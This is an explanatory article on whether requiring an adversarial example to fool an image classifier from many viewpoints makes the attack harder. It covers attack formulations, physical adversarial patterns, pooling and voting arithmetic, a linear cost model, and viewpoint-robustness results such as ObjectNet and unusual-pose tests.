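# Adversarial examples seen from many viewpoints: does consistency across views make image classifiers harder to fool?

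## What does it mean to fool a classifier from more than one viewpoint?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) recounts an early demonstration in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made invisible changes to a picture of a vehicle, and a network labelled the result an ostrich.

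Much of this research deals with one stored picture at a time. But a camera can see a physical object from many sides, and a pattern that fools the classifier from the front may fail from the left. Here, "viewpoint" or "view" means both the camera's position and direction relative to the object and the image it takes from there. Whether extra views protect a classifier depends on which of several quite different things the attacker has to achieve with them.

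### How an attack finds its perturbation

A classifier computes a probability for each class it knows, and its label is the class with the highest probability. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually has 1,000 classes. An attacker who wants a photograph of a mug to be labelled as something else only has to make another class more probable than "mug", and can do this without driving the probability of "mug" to zero.

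The usual way to bring this about borrows the machinery of training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The algorithm relies on the gradient, which records how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each parameter. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the same kind of gradient for the pixels, and changes the pixels so that the loss goes up. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the standard statement of the problem:

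$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\Delta,\ y)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label, $\Delta$ the change and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 means that no value may change by more than four steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change.

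The fast gradient sign method solves this problem crudely in one step, raising each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if an increase would raise the loss and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ otherwise. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into the permitted region after any step that exceeds the budget. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes this procedure as widely used.

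An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Untargeted attacks are usually easier. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that they only have to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, whereas a targeted attack has to raise its confidence in the chosen one.

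Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the full list of scores or just the top label. Even with this limited access, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). A black-box attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and rely on the two models making similar mistakes.

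Researchers who test defences nonetheless favour the white-box setting. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They see very little evidence that a defence works until it has withstood adaptive attacks, which are designed with that knowledge.

### Editing a file and altering an object

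The formula above assumes that the attacker can directly change the pixels the classifier receives, which *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes is difficult in the real world. An attacker who cannot reach the image file has to change the object before a camera photographs it, by printing a pattern on it, putting stickers on it or projecting light onto it. The pattern must still fool the classifier in the resulting photo, and *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise among the things that can stop it from working.

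Attackers can still use gradients here, because a computer can simulate the camera. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) treats an object's surface colours as a flat image, called its texture. For any one pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a background term. The attacker can therefore work out which patch of the surface to darken to make a given pixel darker.

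The difference between editing image files and altering an object's surface becomes much larger with several views. An attacker who can edit 12 stored photographs can perturb each one separately, which amounts to 12 single-view attacks. If the attacker instead paints a mug, the same paint has to work in every photograph that shows it.

### One mug, 12 photographs, three demands

Suppose a camera takes 12 photographs of a mug, one every 30 degrees around it.

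The least demanding attacker needs the classifier to fail on only one of the 12 views, and can choose which one. The attacker can create a single-view adversarial example by optimising a perturbation for one fixed image. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the mug untouched and look for an adversarial viewpoint, which is a camera position from which the classifier gets the mug wrong, perhaps one where the handle is out of sight.

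A much more ambitious attacker wants an all-view adversarial example, a single pattern on the mug that makes the classifier mislabel all 12 photographs. Han, Deng and Huang (2026) fool classifiers by projecting faint patterns of light onto objects, and in *VIPA* they define this goal formally. For every classifier in a set and every viewpoint in a set, the top label must be wrong (or must be the chosen target), and each photograph must stay close to its unaltered counterpart.

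Actual attacks rarely meet such a strict demand. The standard method is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises one perturbation for its average effect over randomly sampled views and conditions. Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Han and colleagues also average their loss over viewpoints, and report the share of trials in which the attack works. A pattern that fools 11 of the 12 mug photographs would score 92% on this measure but fail the every-view demand.

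Attacks are also harder to score because a classifier does not always give an unaltered object the same label from every angle. Han and colleagues give the example of a clock labeled "wall clock" or "analog clock" depending on the classifier or the angle. They take the majority label across the unaltered views as the true one. Without some such rule, mistakes the classifier would have made anyway would count as successful attacks.

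The remaining demand applies to a multi-view model, which takes all 12 photographs and gives one joint answer. The attacker needs that answer to be wrong, and individual photographs matter only through their effect on it. The simplest way to get a joint answer is to average the scores from all the photographs before choosing a label. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) does this, although its "views" are altered copies of one photograph. Other multi-view networks combine their inputs at an earlier stage.

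An attack can fool a classifier on every view and still not fool the pooled answer. Suppose that in each of 12 photographs "mug" gets a probability of 0.40 and a wrong label gets 0.45, but the wrong label is different each time (bowl, vase, bucket and so on). All 12 individual answers are wrong. When the probabilities are averaged, "mug" stays at 0.40 while each wrong label falls to about 0.04, so the pooled answer is correct. If the same wrong label wins in all 12 photographs, the pooled answer is wrong too, which is one reason to keep targeted and untargeted results separate.

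An attacker also doesn't have to fool most views to corrupt the pooled answer. Suppose a classifier sees 12 photographs of a mug. On three it gives "bowl" 0.99 and "mug" 0.01, and on the other nine it gives "mug" 0.50 and "bowl" 0.45. "Bowl" averages 0.585 and "mug" about 0.38, so the pooled answer is wrong even though the classifier is right on nine photographs, because its three errors are much more confident than its correct answers. A majority vote would have returned "mug", so the attacker's task depends on the pooling rule as well as the number of views.

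### Two meanings of "stronger"

Calling an all-view adversarial example a stronger threat than a single-view one could mean either that the attack is harder to achieve or that it does more damage when it succeeds.

Papernot and colleagues rank attacks by difficulty. Their scale of goals starts with merely lowering the classifier's confidence and ends with turning one specific input into one specific wrong label. Their scale of knowledge runs from an attacker who has the training data and the network down to one who has only a collection of past inputs and outputs. (The "strongest" adversary in their scheme is the one who knows the most, and so has the easiest job, which adds to the confusion.)

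The damage an adversarial example can do depends on where the system operates. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, could make a detector miss a stop sign in a single image with a tiny change, but they dismissed the result as having no practical significance. A car approaching a sign sees it in many frames, from changing distances and angles. They judged that an example poses no threat to most real-world systems if it fails under such changes. For a stop sign, a pattern that works across views is therefore more dangerous, though also harder to make.

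The two meanings differ when the attacker controls the camera. A fraudster who uploads one photograph to a website needs to fool the classifier from only one view, and gains nothing from a pattern that also works from behind. Real attackers may not need optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the system had marked as uncertain. Their creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no specific security concern. A result showing that extra views make an attack harder therefore settles the question of danger only for systems whose attackers actually face those views.

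### Measuring difficulty

Carlini and colleagues describe two common measures for single images. One is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, averaged over many images. The other is how badly the classifier does under the worst perturbation within a fixed budget. Researchers usually can't compute that worst case exactly, so they run the best attacks they have, and a weak attack makes a classifier look safer than it is.

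Researchers often report the attack success rate, which is the share of tested images or views on which the attack produces the intended wrong label, or the accuracy that remains under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks can often reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, helps considerably but doesn't solve the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a defended network, Swin-L, at 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at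 half that budget. Changing each pixel value by at most four brightness steps therefore makes this network mislabel roughly a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. All of these figures are for single images.

Pixel budgets fit physical objects less well. Carlini and colleagues call them a highly limited model of real threats, useful mainly because they are precise. For a painted object, the size of the change also depends on whether one measures it in the texture or in the rendered pictures. Athalye and colleagues compare the pictures before and after the change, since those are what the classifier receives.

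*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker's capability by knowledge and computational effort as well as by such constraints. With several viewpoints there is one more quantity to count, the number of training views, meaning the views the attacker uses while optimising the pattern. Han and colleagues varied it on three physical scenes and tested each pattern from 20 camera positions that had played no part in the optimisation:

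| Training views | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

These figures are averages over viewpoints and over three standard classifiers, and the attack had access to all three. Even at the best untargeted figure, about one of the 12 mug photographs would, on average, keep its correct label.

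The different measures may not increase together. Going from one training view to 18 increased the visible colour change in the untargeted attack only from about 1.45 to 1.62 on a standard scale of perceived difference. But extra views add computation, because each optimisation step has to render the scene from every view and run the classifiers on the results. With 18 views, the attack took 30 to 45 minutes on a laptop, plus about 15 minutes to build a simulation of each scene. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per image to attack a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The tasks and machines are too different for an exact comparison, but measuring only the size of the perturbation would suggest that the additional views made the attack hardly any more difficult.

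### Why detectors are a separate case

Some of the best evidence about viewpoints comes from object detectors rather than classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. A detector, as *ObjectSeeker* (2022) defines it, outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence, and reports only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A detector can therefore be fooled in several ways. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes making the detector miss an object, give it the wrong label, or report an object that is not there.

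Hiding an object from a detector is hard because the detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes around the object before it keeps the best one. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) notes that the attacker has to defeat all of them at once, and calls this "a much harder task" than fooling a single classifier. Attacking a detector in one photograph is therefore somewhat like having to fool a classifier from every view.

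An attack that fails against a detector might therefore still work against a classifier. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which another team's altered stop signs fooled a classifier that received cropped pictures of the sign, but a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, still found the same signs reliably.

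## Why would more views make an attack harder, and when would they not?

For each view of the mug, such as the front or the left, there is a set of perturbations within the budget that make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker who has to fool both views must choose from the intersection of the two sets, which contains the perturbations that work on both. A third view can shrink that intersection or leave it unchanged. An attacker who needs only one failure can choose from the union of the sets, which contains every perturbation that works on at least one view, and an extra view can enlarge the union or leave it unchanged.

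The same logic applies to perturbation size. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools a single view has size 2 for the easiest of the 12 mug photographs and size 6 for the hardest. An attacker who can choose the view needs only size 2, while one who must fool all 12 with the same pattern needs at least size 6, and usually more, because the smallest pattern that fools the hardest view may not affect the others. Adding a 13th view that can be fooled at size 1 lowers the first attacker's minimum to 1 but doesn't help the second.

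This argument doesn't establish how much harder the attack becomes. A 13th photograph taken one degree away from the 12th would rule out almost nothing. The argument also applies only to the views from which the attack must succeed, not to those used to prepare it. Han and colleagues' success rates rose with the number of training views because the extra views gave the attacker more information while the 20 test positions stayed the same.

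### A linear model of the cost

The size of the intersection depends on how similarly the views respond to the same change. A simple model illustrates this. Suppose one perturbation $\Delta$ affects $V$ views, and each view's loss changes linearly with $\Delta$. View $i$ has a gradient $g_i$ of length $G$, and its label flips once the loss has risen by a margin $m$, so the attacker needs $g_i \cdot \Delta \ge m$ for every view. Every pair of gradients has the same cosine $c$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if a change that raises one view's loss tends to lower the other's.

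For a single view, the cheapest perturbation follows the gradient and has Euclidean length $m/G$. With $V$ views in identical positions, the best compromise points along the sum of the gradients, so $\Delta = a\sum_j g_j$ for some number $a$. Each view's loss then rises by $aG^2(1+(V-1)c)$. Setting this equal to $m$ fixes $a$, and the length of $\Delta$ follows:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \frac{m}{G}\sqrt{\frac{V}{1+(V-1)c}}$$

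For 12 views with unrelated gradients ($c=0$), the all-view perturbation is 3.46 times as large as the single-view one. At $c=0.3$ it is 1.67 times as large, and at $c=1$ the two are the same size. Whenever $c$ is above zero, the factor can never exceed $1/\sqrt{c}$, however many views are added. At $c=0.3$ this limit is 1.83, so adding views beyond 12 increases the perturbation by less than 10%. With unrelated gradients there is no limit, and 100 views require a perturbation ten times as large as a single view does.

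If the views' gradients disagree slightly, the attack needs a much larger perturbation. At $c=-0.05$, 12 views require a perturbation 5.2 times as large as one view does. At $c=-1/11$, the 12 gradients cancel exactly, and no perturbation can raise all the losses at once.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved a lemma with the same geometry in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Among perturbations at right angles to each other, at most $1/\alpha^2$ can each achieve a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible progress along one gradient. The multi-view case swaps the roles of perturbations and gradients. One perturbation facing 12 gradients at right angles to each other can achieve at most 29% of the best possible progress on all of them at once, so it has to be 3.46 times as long to make full progress on each.

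The closest published theorem concerns networks that perform several tasks on one image, such as estimating depth and outlining objects. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a small perturbation can raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. If every pair of task gradients has the same correlation $c$, this increase is proportional to $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)c)/M}$, the reciprocal of the linear model's factor. The mathematics also applies to views, because the classifier's output from each camera position is a different function of the same paint, much as each task's output is a different function of the same image. But the theorem is about the average loss, which can be high even if some tasks (or views) don't fail.

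Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether adding tasks makes a model harder to attack, using 935 models that combined up to 11 tasks. They confirmed that it does under Euclidean budgets. Extra tasks did not reliably help under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, against larger perturbations, or in larger networks. With two of the larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task. The researchers concluded that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. If this carries over to viewpoints, adding a view that the classifier handles badly could weaken a joint system.

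Parameter sharing is another reason to be careful with the analogy. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) links greater parameter sharing between tasks to greater vulnerability. With views of a mug, the same network usually processes every photograph, so all the parameters are shared.

### Where gradients conflict and where they never meet

A distant camera sees about half of the mug's outer wall. Cameras 30 degrees apart share about five-sixths of the wall each one sees, and cameras on opposite sides share none.

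Views that share no painted surface can't conflict, because the attacker can alter what one view shows without changing the other. Their gradients are at right angles, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation still grows, and two equal patches together are 1.41 times as long as one. An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each spot separately, so the attacker can change both the front and the back by the full amount allowed. If each of 12 views had its own patch, the perturbation that fools all of them would be 3.46 times as large as one that fools a single view under the Euclidean norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same perturbation would be no larger than the one needed for the hardest single view.

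When several views show the same paint, the attacker may face a conflict. Suppose that darkening a spot beside the handle lowers the classifier's "mug" score for the front view, but that the spot must be lightened to lower the score for the view from 60 degrees round. The spot can have only one colour, so the conflict remains under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the lemma about right angles to perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. It constructs $k$ such perturbations at right angles to one another, each making $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible progress. The square-root penalty can therefore appear under the $\ell_\infty$ norm too, as long as all the views depend on the same pixels.

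Conflicts also make a good pattern harder to find when one exists. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, studied this by optimising the paint on a simulated car to fool object detectors. They note that similar views produce nearly the same gradient, which adds little information and makes the steps too large, while gradients from very different views can cancel. They therefore sort the views by loss and subtract from each gradient whatever overlaps with those earlier in the order. Together with a correction for viewing distance, this raised the attack's success across angles by 11.03% on average over earlier methods. The method can't resolve a complete conflict, because if two gradients are exactly opposed, the subtraction leaves nothing of the second one.

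An attack can also lose progress on parts of the object that are out of view. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), another paper about detectors, points out that the attack's gradient reaches only the surface visible from the current viewpoint. A separate term that keeps the pattern smooth, and therefore printable, acts on the whole surface at every step. While the camera is at the front, smoothing can wear away the pattern that earlier steps built up at the back.

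Needing a separate patch for each side of an object makes an attack harder unless the attacker may paint the whole object. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) shows that a camera on one side can lose sight of a modified area on the other, and uses several stickers instead of one. If the number of stickers or the painted area were limited, each additional side would use up more of that limit.

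### Voting and correlated failures

The linear model treats success as all or nothing, but a physical attack usually works on only some photographs. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of their printed turtle from different positions. The classifier gave the target label, "rifle", in 82 of them, another wrong label in 16 and a turtle label in two.

Suppose a system takes five photographs of the adversarial turtle, and each independently has an 82% chance of being classified as "rifle". All five are classified that way with probability $0.82^5$, or 37%, and at least three are 96% of the time. The turtle would therefore usually fail to fool a system that acts only when all five labels match, but it would nearly always fool one that takes a majority vote. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the success rate per photograph is 98%, and all five are misclassified 90% of the time.

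Independence is a strong assumption, since a pattern that works from one position probably also works from the next one along. One simple way to model this is to assume that, with some probability, all five photographs share a single outcome, and that otherwise they are independent. That probability is then also the correlation between any two views:

| Correlation between views | "Rifle" in all five | "Rifle" in at least three | "Rifle" in at least one |
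|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Correlation between views makes an attack more likely to succeed if it must fool the classifier in every view, but less likely if it needs to fool only a majority of views or just one. If the views are perfectly correlated, an attack is as likely to succeed against five photographs as against one.

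The effect on a majority vote reverses when the attack works on fewer than half of the views. If it succeeds 30% of the time on each view, it wins at least three of five independent votes only 16% of the time, and correlation between views raises that figure towards 30%. Voting therefore makes a classifier harder to fool if it already resists the attack on most views, and easier to fool if it doesn't.

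Simulations by Athalye and colleagues suggest that an attack's outcomes in different poses of the same object are substantially correlated. The simulations tested 200 altered objects in 100 random poses each. On average, the attack produced its target label in 83.4% of poses, but the standard deviation between objects was 21.7 percentage points. If all objects shared the same underlying success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about four points. The observed spread implies a correlation of roughly one third between the outcomes in two random poses of the same object.

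The rule for combining answers also matters in an ensemble, where several models classify the same image. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, compared averaging the models' scores with a unanimity rule that rejects the input whenever the models disagree. They proved that if no permitted perturbation can fool the average, none can fool the unanimity rule, because if every model prefers the same wrong label to the true one, so does their average. The converse doesn't hold, since a few very confident errors can swing an average.

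Jonas and Evans also computed guarantees for small networks that read handwritten digits, within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget. They could certify 72.7% of test images for a single network and 85.6% for the average of ten networks, each trained to protect a different digit. A drawback of the unanimity rule was that the ten networks disagreed on 9.7% of unaltered images. Unlike the voting arithmetic, these guarantees don't depend on failures being independent, but they cover only tiny networks and a simple task.

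### One pattern or a separate change to each image

An attacker who can edit the image files sent to a multi-view model can perturb each image separately instead of using one shared pattern. Suppose the model averages the scores of $V$ images, and each image behaves as in the linear model. A separate perturbation of length $m/G$ on each image moves every score, and so the average, by $m$. The perturbation needed per image is the same size for 12 views as for one, however badly the gradients conflict. A shared pattern would have to be larger by the full factor from the formula above to move the average by $m$. If the attacker can edit only three of the 12 images, each of those perturbations must be four times as large.

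Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, attacked a multi-view network. They computed a separate gradient for each image and limited every perturbation by its $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their network extracts features from each image and keeps the largest value of each feature across the views, rather than averaging scores. A change to one image therefore matters only where that image's value for a feature is, or becomes, the largest. They still found the multi-view network harder to fool than single-view ones, so averaging scores can't be the whole explanation.

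### How much do different inputs have in common?

In the linear model almost everything depends on $c$. Some of the best evidence that $c$ is well above zero comes from a harder problem than fooling a classifier on several views of one mug. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one pattern that would change a classifier's label for most photographs of any subject. Their pattern had a Euclidean norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of a typical image, and it changed the label of 85% of the test photographs. Random noise of the same size changed the label of 10%.

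A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that get different labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the boundaries near different photographs had unrelated orientations, the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that fools most images, or roughly 20,000. They found that the shortest routes across the boundary lie mostly within a small set of shared directions. A random pattern built from 100 of these directions fooled 38% of new images.

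Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned this into theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. If the boundaries are locally flat and the shortest routes across them fit into $k$ dimensions, a universal pattern exists whose size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, however many images there are. This suggests that the difficulty of an all-view attack depends on the number of distinct directions in which the views can be fooled, rather than on the number of views. The result doesn't carry over directly to a pattern painted on a mug, because the theorem counts an image as fooled if either adding or subtracting the pattern works, and a painted pattern can't be switched to its negative between views.

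The flat theory also predicts that fooling deep networks takes larger patterns than it does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature: along certain directions, the boundaries near many images bend inwards, so a smaller change crosses them. They found such directions using only 100 images from CIFAR-10. Random combinations of these directions fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the size that random noise would have needed. If views of an object share directions like these, the linear model overstates how large a pattern must be to fool all of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) argues that the curvature conditions are hard to verify in practice, and proves related results under more flexible ones.

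Universal patterns still only partly show how attacks work across viewpoints, because they stay fixed in the image frame while paint moves with the object. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations don't automatically keep working when the image is transformed. In *One Noise to Rule Them All*, Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024) optimised one noise pattern to add to several rendered views of the same object. It lowered the classifier's confidence across more angles than single-view attacks did, especially when the noise was weak. This again suggests that the views have something in common, but the noise wasn't attached to the object's surface.

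We can learn more about the size of the intersection from research on fooling two models with one perturbation. For an average image of a handwritten digit, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 perturbations at right angles to each other that fooled one simple network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second. With convolutional networks, the type long standard for images, the numbers fell to about 15 and two. A large overlap is common but not guaranteed, as they also constructed a task on which adversarial examples did not transfer at all between two kinds of model.

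Measuring $c$ on the unaltered object could also make a classifier seem harder to fool than it is. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on the chance that one perturbation fools two models, and shows that gradients at right angles are not enough to keep this chance low. The models also have to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes. Otherwise, two decision boundaries can lie very close together even though the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. The same would apply to two views of a mug. Their gradients may look unrelated on the unaltered mug, yet a slightly larger perturbation could cross both boundaries.

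Shared directions may also depend on the classifier's training. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) finds that for ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits, the perturbations that fool the network on individual images lie mostly in a small common subspace, but for adversarially trained networks they do not. If the same is true across viewpoints, $c$ would be lower for an adversarially trained classifier, and each additional view would add more difficulty for the attacker.

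## How well do classifiers recognise the same object from different angles?

The linear model had the same margin for every view, so it was equally hard to fool from any angle. Real classifiers have smaller margins on some views than on others, and they mislabel some views of unaltered objects, so an attacker doesn't have to change anything to fool them from those angles. Several groups have measured how common such views are when camera positions aren't chosen to cause errors, and the measured rates have changed a lot since 2019.

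### Why common views are easier

People mostly photograph things from convenient angles. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, notes that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, say that ImageNet and similar collections contain only one picture of each physical object. A network may therefore train on pictures of a thousand giraffes without getting two views of any one of them. *Every9D-22M* (2026) still found a strong viewpoint bias in existing collections of photographs labelled with each object's orientation.

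Training minimises the average loss over all these photographs, so rare views contribute little to the gradient. If one mug photograph in 1,000 shows the underside, a network that always gets the underside wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on mugs.

A rare view of one object can also look like a common view of another. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a model that mistook a mattress, seen from the front, for a computer. They attribute this to the training data, in which closed laptops are much more common than mattresses from that angle. Suppose one mattress photograph in 1,000 shows a plain rectangle, compared with one laptop photograph in 20. If the two classes are equally common, a plain rectangle is 50 times as likely to be a laptop as a mattress, so a classifier that has learned its training data well will label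 the mattress a laptop.

Training on more views of each object reduces errors, with diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues filmed people turning toys and household objects in their hands, retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the frames, and tested it on ImageNet photographs. With 12 objects per category, the error rate fell from 33.0% with one image per object to 27.5% with ten and 24.8% with 40. Using more objects helped much more. With the total fixed at 1,100 training images per category, using 30 objects instead of one cut the error rate from 60.6% to 21.4%. But the test photographs mostly showed common angles, so the experiment probably understates how much extra views help with rare ones.

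### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built a test set without these habits. They paid workers to photograph household objects at home, and assigned each photograph a room, one of 50 rotations of the object and one of three camera angles (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees). Workers saw an animated box in the required pose instead of an example photograph, and could match the pose to within about 20 degrees. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 images. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

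On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly, and retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet images per class raised this only to 50%. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

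It's hard to tell how much of the drop comes from viewpoint. Turning the object and moving the camera both change the viewpoint, but the rooms and the individual objects were also unfamiliar. Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst settings of each factor and found gaps of 15 points for the camera angle, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the room. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. A class has about 160 images, or about 53 per camera angle. Even if the angle made no difference, the best and worst of three groups that size would differ by roughly ten points by chance.

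Clutter in the images also lowers accuracy. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the classifiers whole scenes, often containing several objects, when only one label counted as correct. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that showing the classifier only the box around the object recovers at most about 30 points of the drop. Viewpoint, rotation, occlusion and unfamiliar objects would then account for at least 15 points.

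Newer networks have closed most of the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a network that is trained to match images with captions and labels an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. Without any training on ObjectNet, its largest version scores 88.2% on the 113 shared classes and 79.0% on all 313. Google's SigLIP 2, a similar network, scores 88.0% and 78.1%. Size matters a lot, as the smallest Perception Encoder, with about a twentieth of the parameters for processing images, scores 71.9% on the shared classes. The largest scores 85.4% on ImageNet, so the 40-point drop has disappeared, although ImageNet's 1,000 classes make it harder in one respect.

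Perception Encoder was also trained on 22 million captioned videos, which often show an object from more than one side. This training raised its ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2%. However, the videos also came with detailed new captions, so the improvement may not come from the extra views.

### Unusual poses, and how people compare

Computer graphics can turn an object while changing little else. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, rendered at angles all the way round each of three axes and against three backgrounds. On average, accuracy was 29.5 points lower in unusual poses than within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the best network, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, to 45.5 for the worst. Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by about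 90 degrees out of the image plane, a position in which even the best network labelled a tank "shield".

The backgrounds probably caused some of these errors. Abbas and Deny turned the object but left the scene behind it upright, and the best networks did better with a plain grey background. Abbas and Deny also used only objects that a standard network labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, which affected the size of the drop.

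The drop was much smaller with real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these frames was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. The videos probably missed many of the stranger angles that a computer can render. The frames and photographs also showed different objects and backgrounds, so viewpoint may not account for the whole drop.

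In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test. They rendered objects from 51 categories without a background and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Each person took the test twice with the same pictures. The first time, half of the people saw each picture for 150 milliseconds and the other half for 40 milliseconds, before flickering coloured noise replaced it. The second time, everyone could look for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

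| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three rows are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. This is the cleanest of these comparisons because it shows the same object upright and turned, with no background. The image-only networks did almost as well when the object was only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the renderings can't explain the drop.

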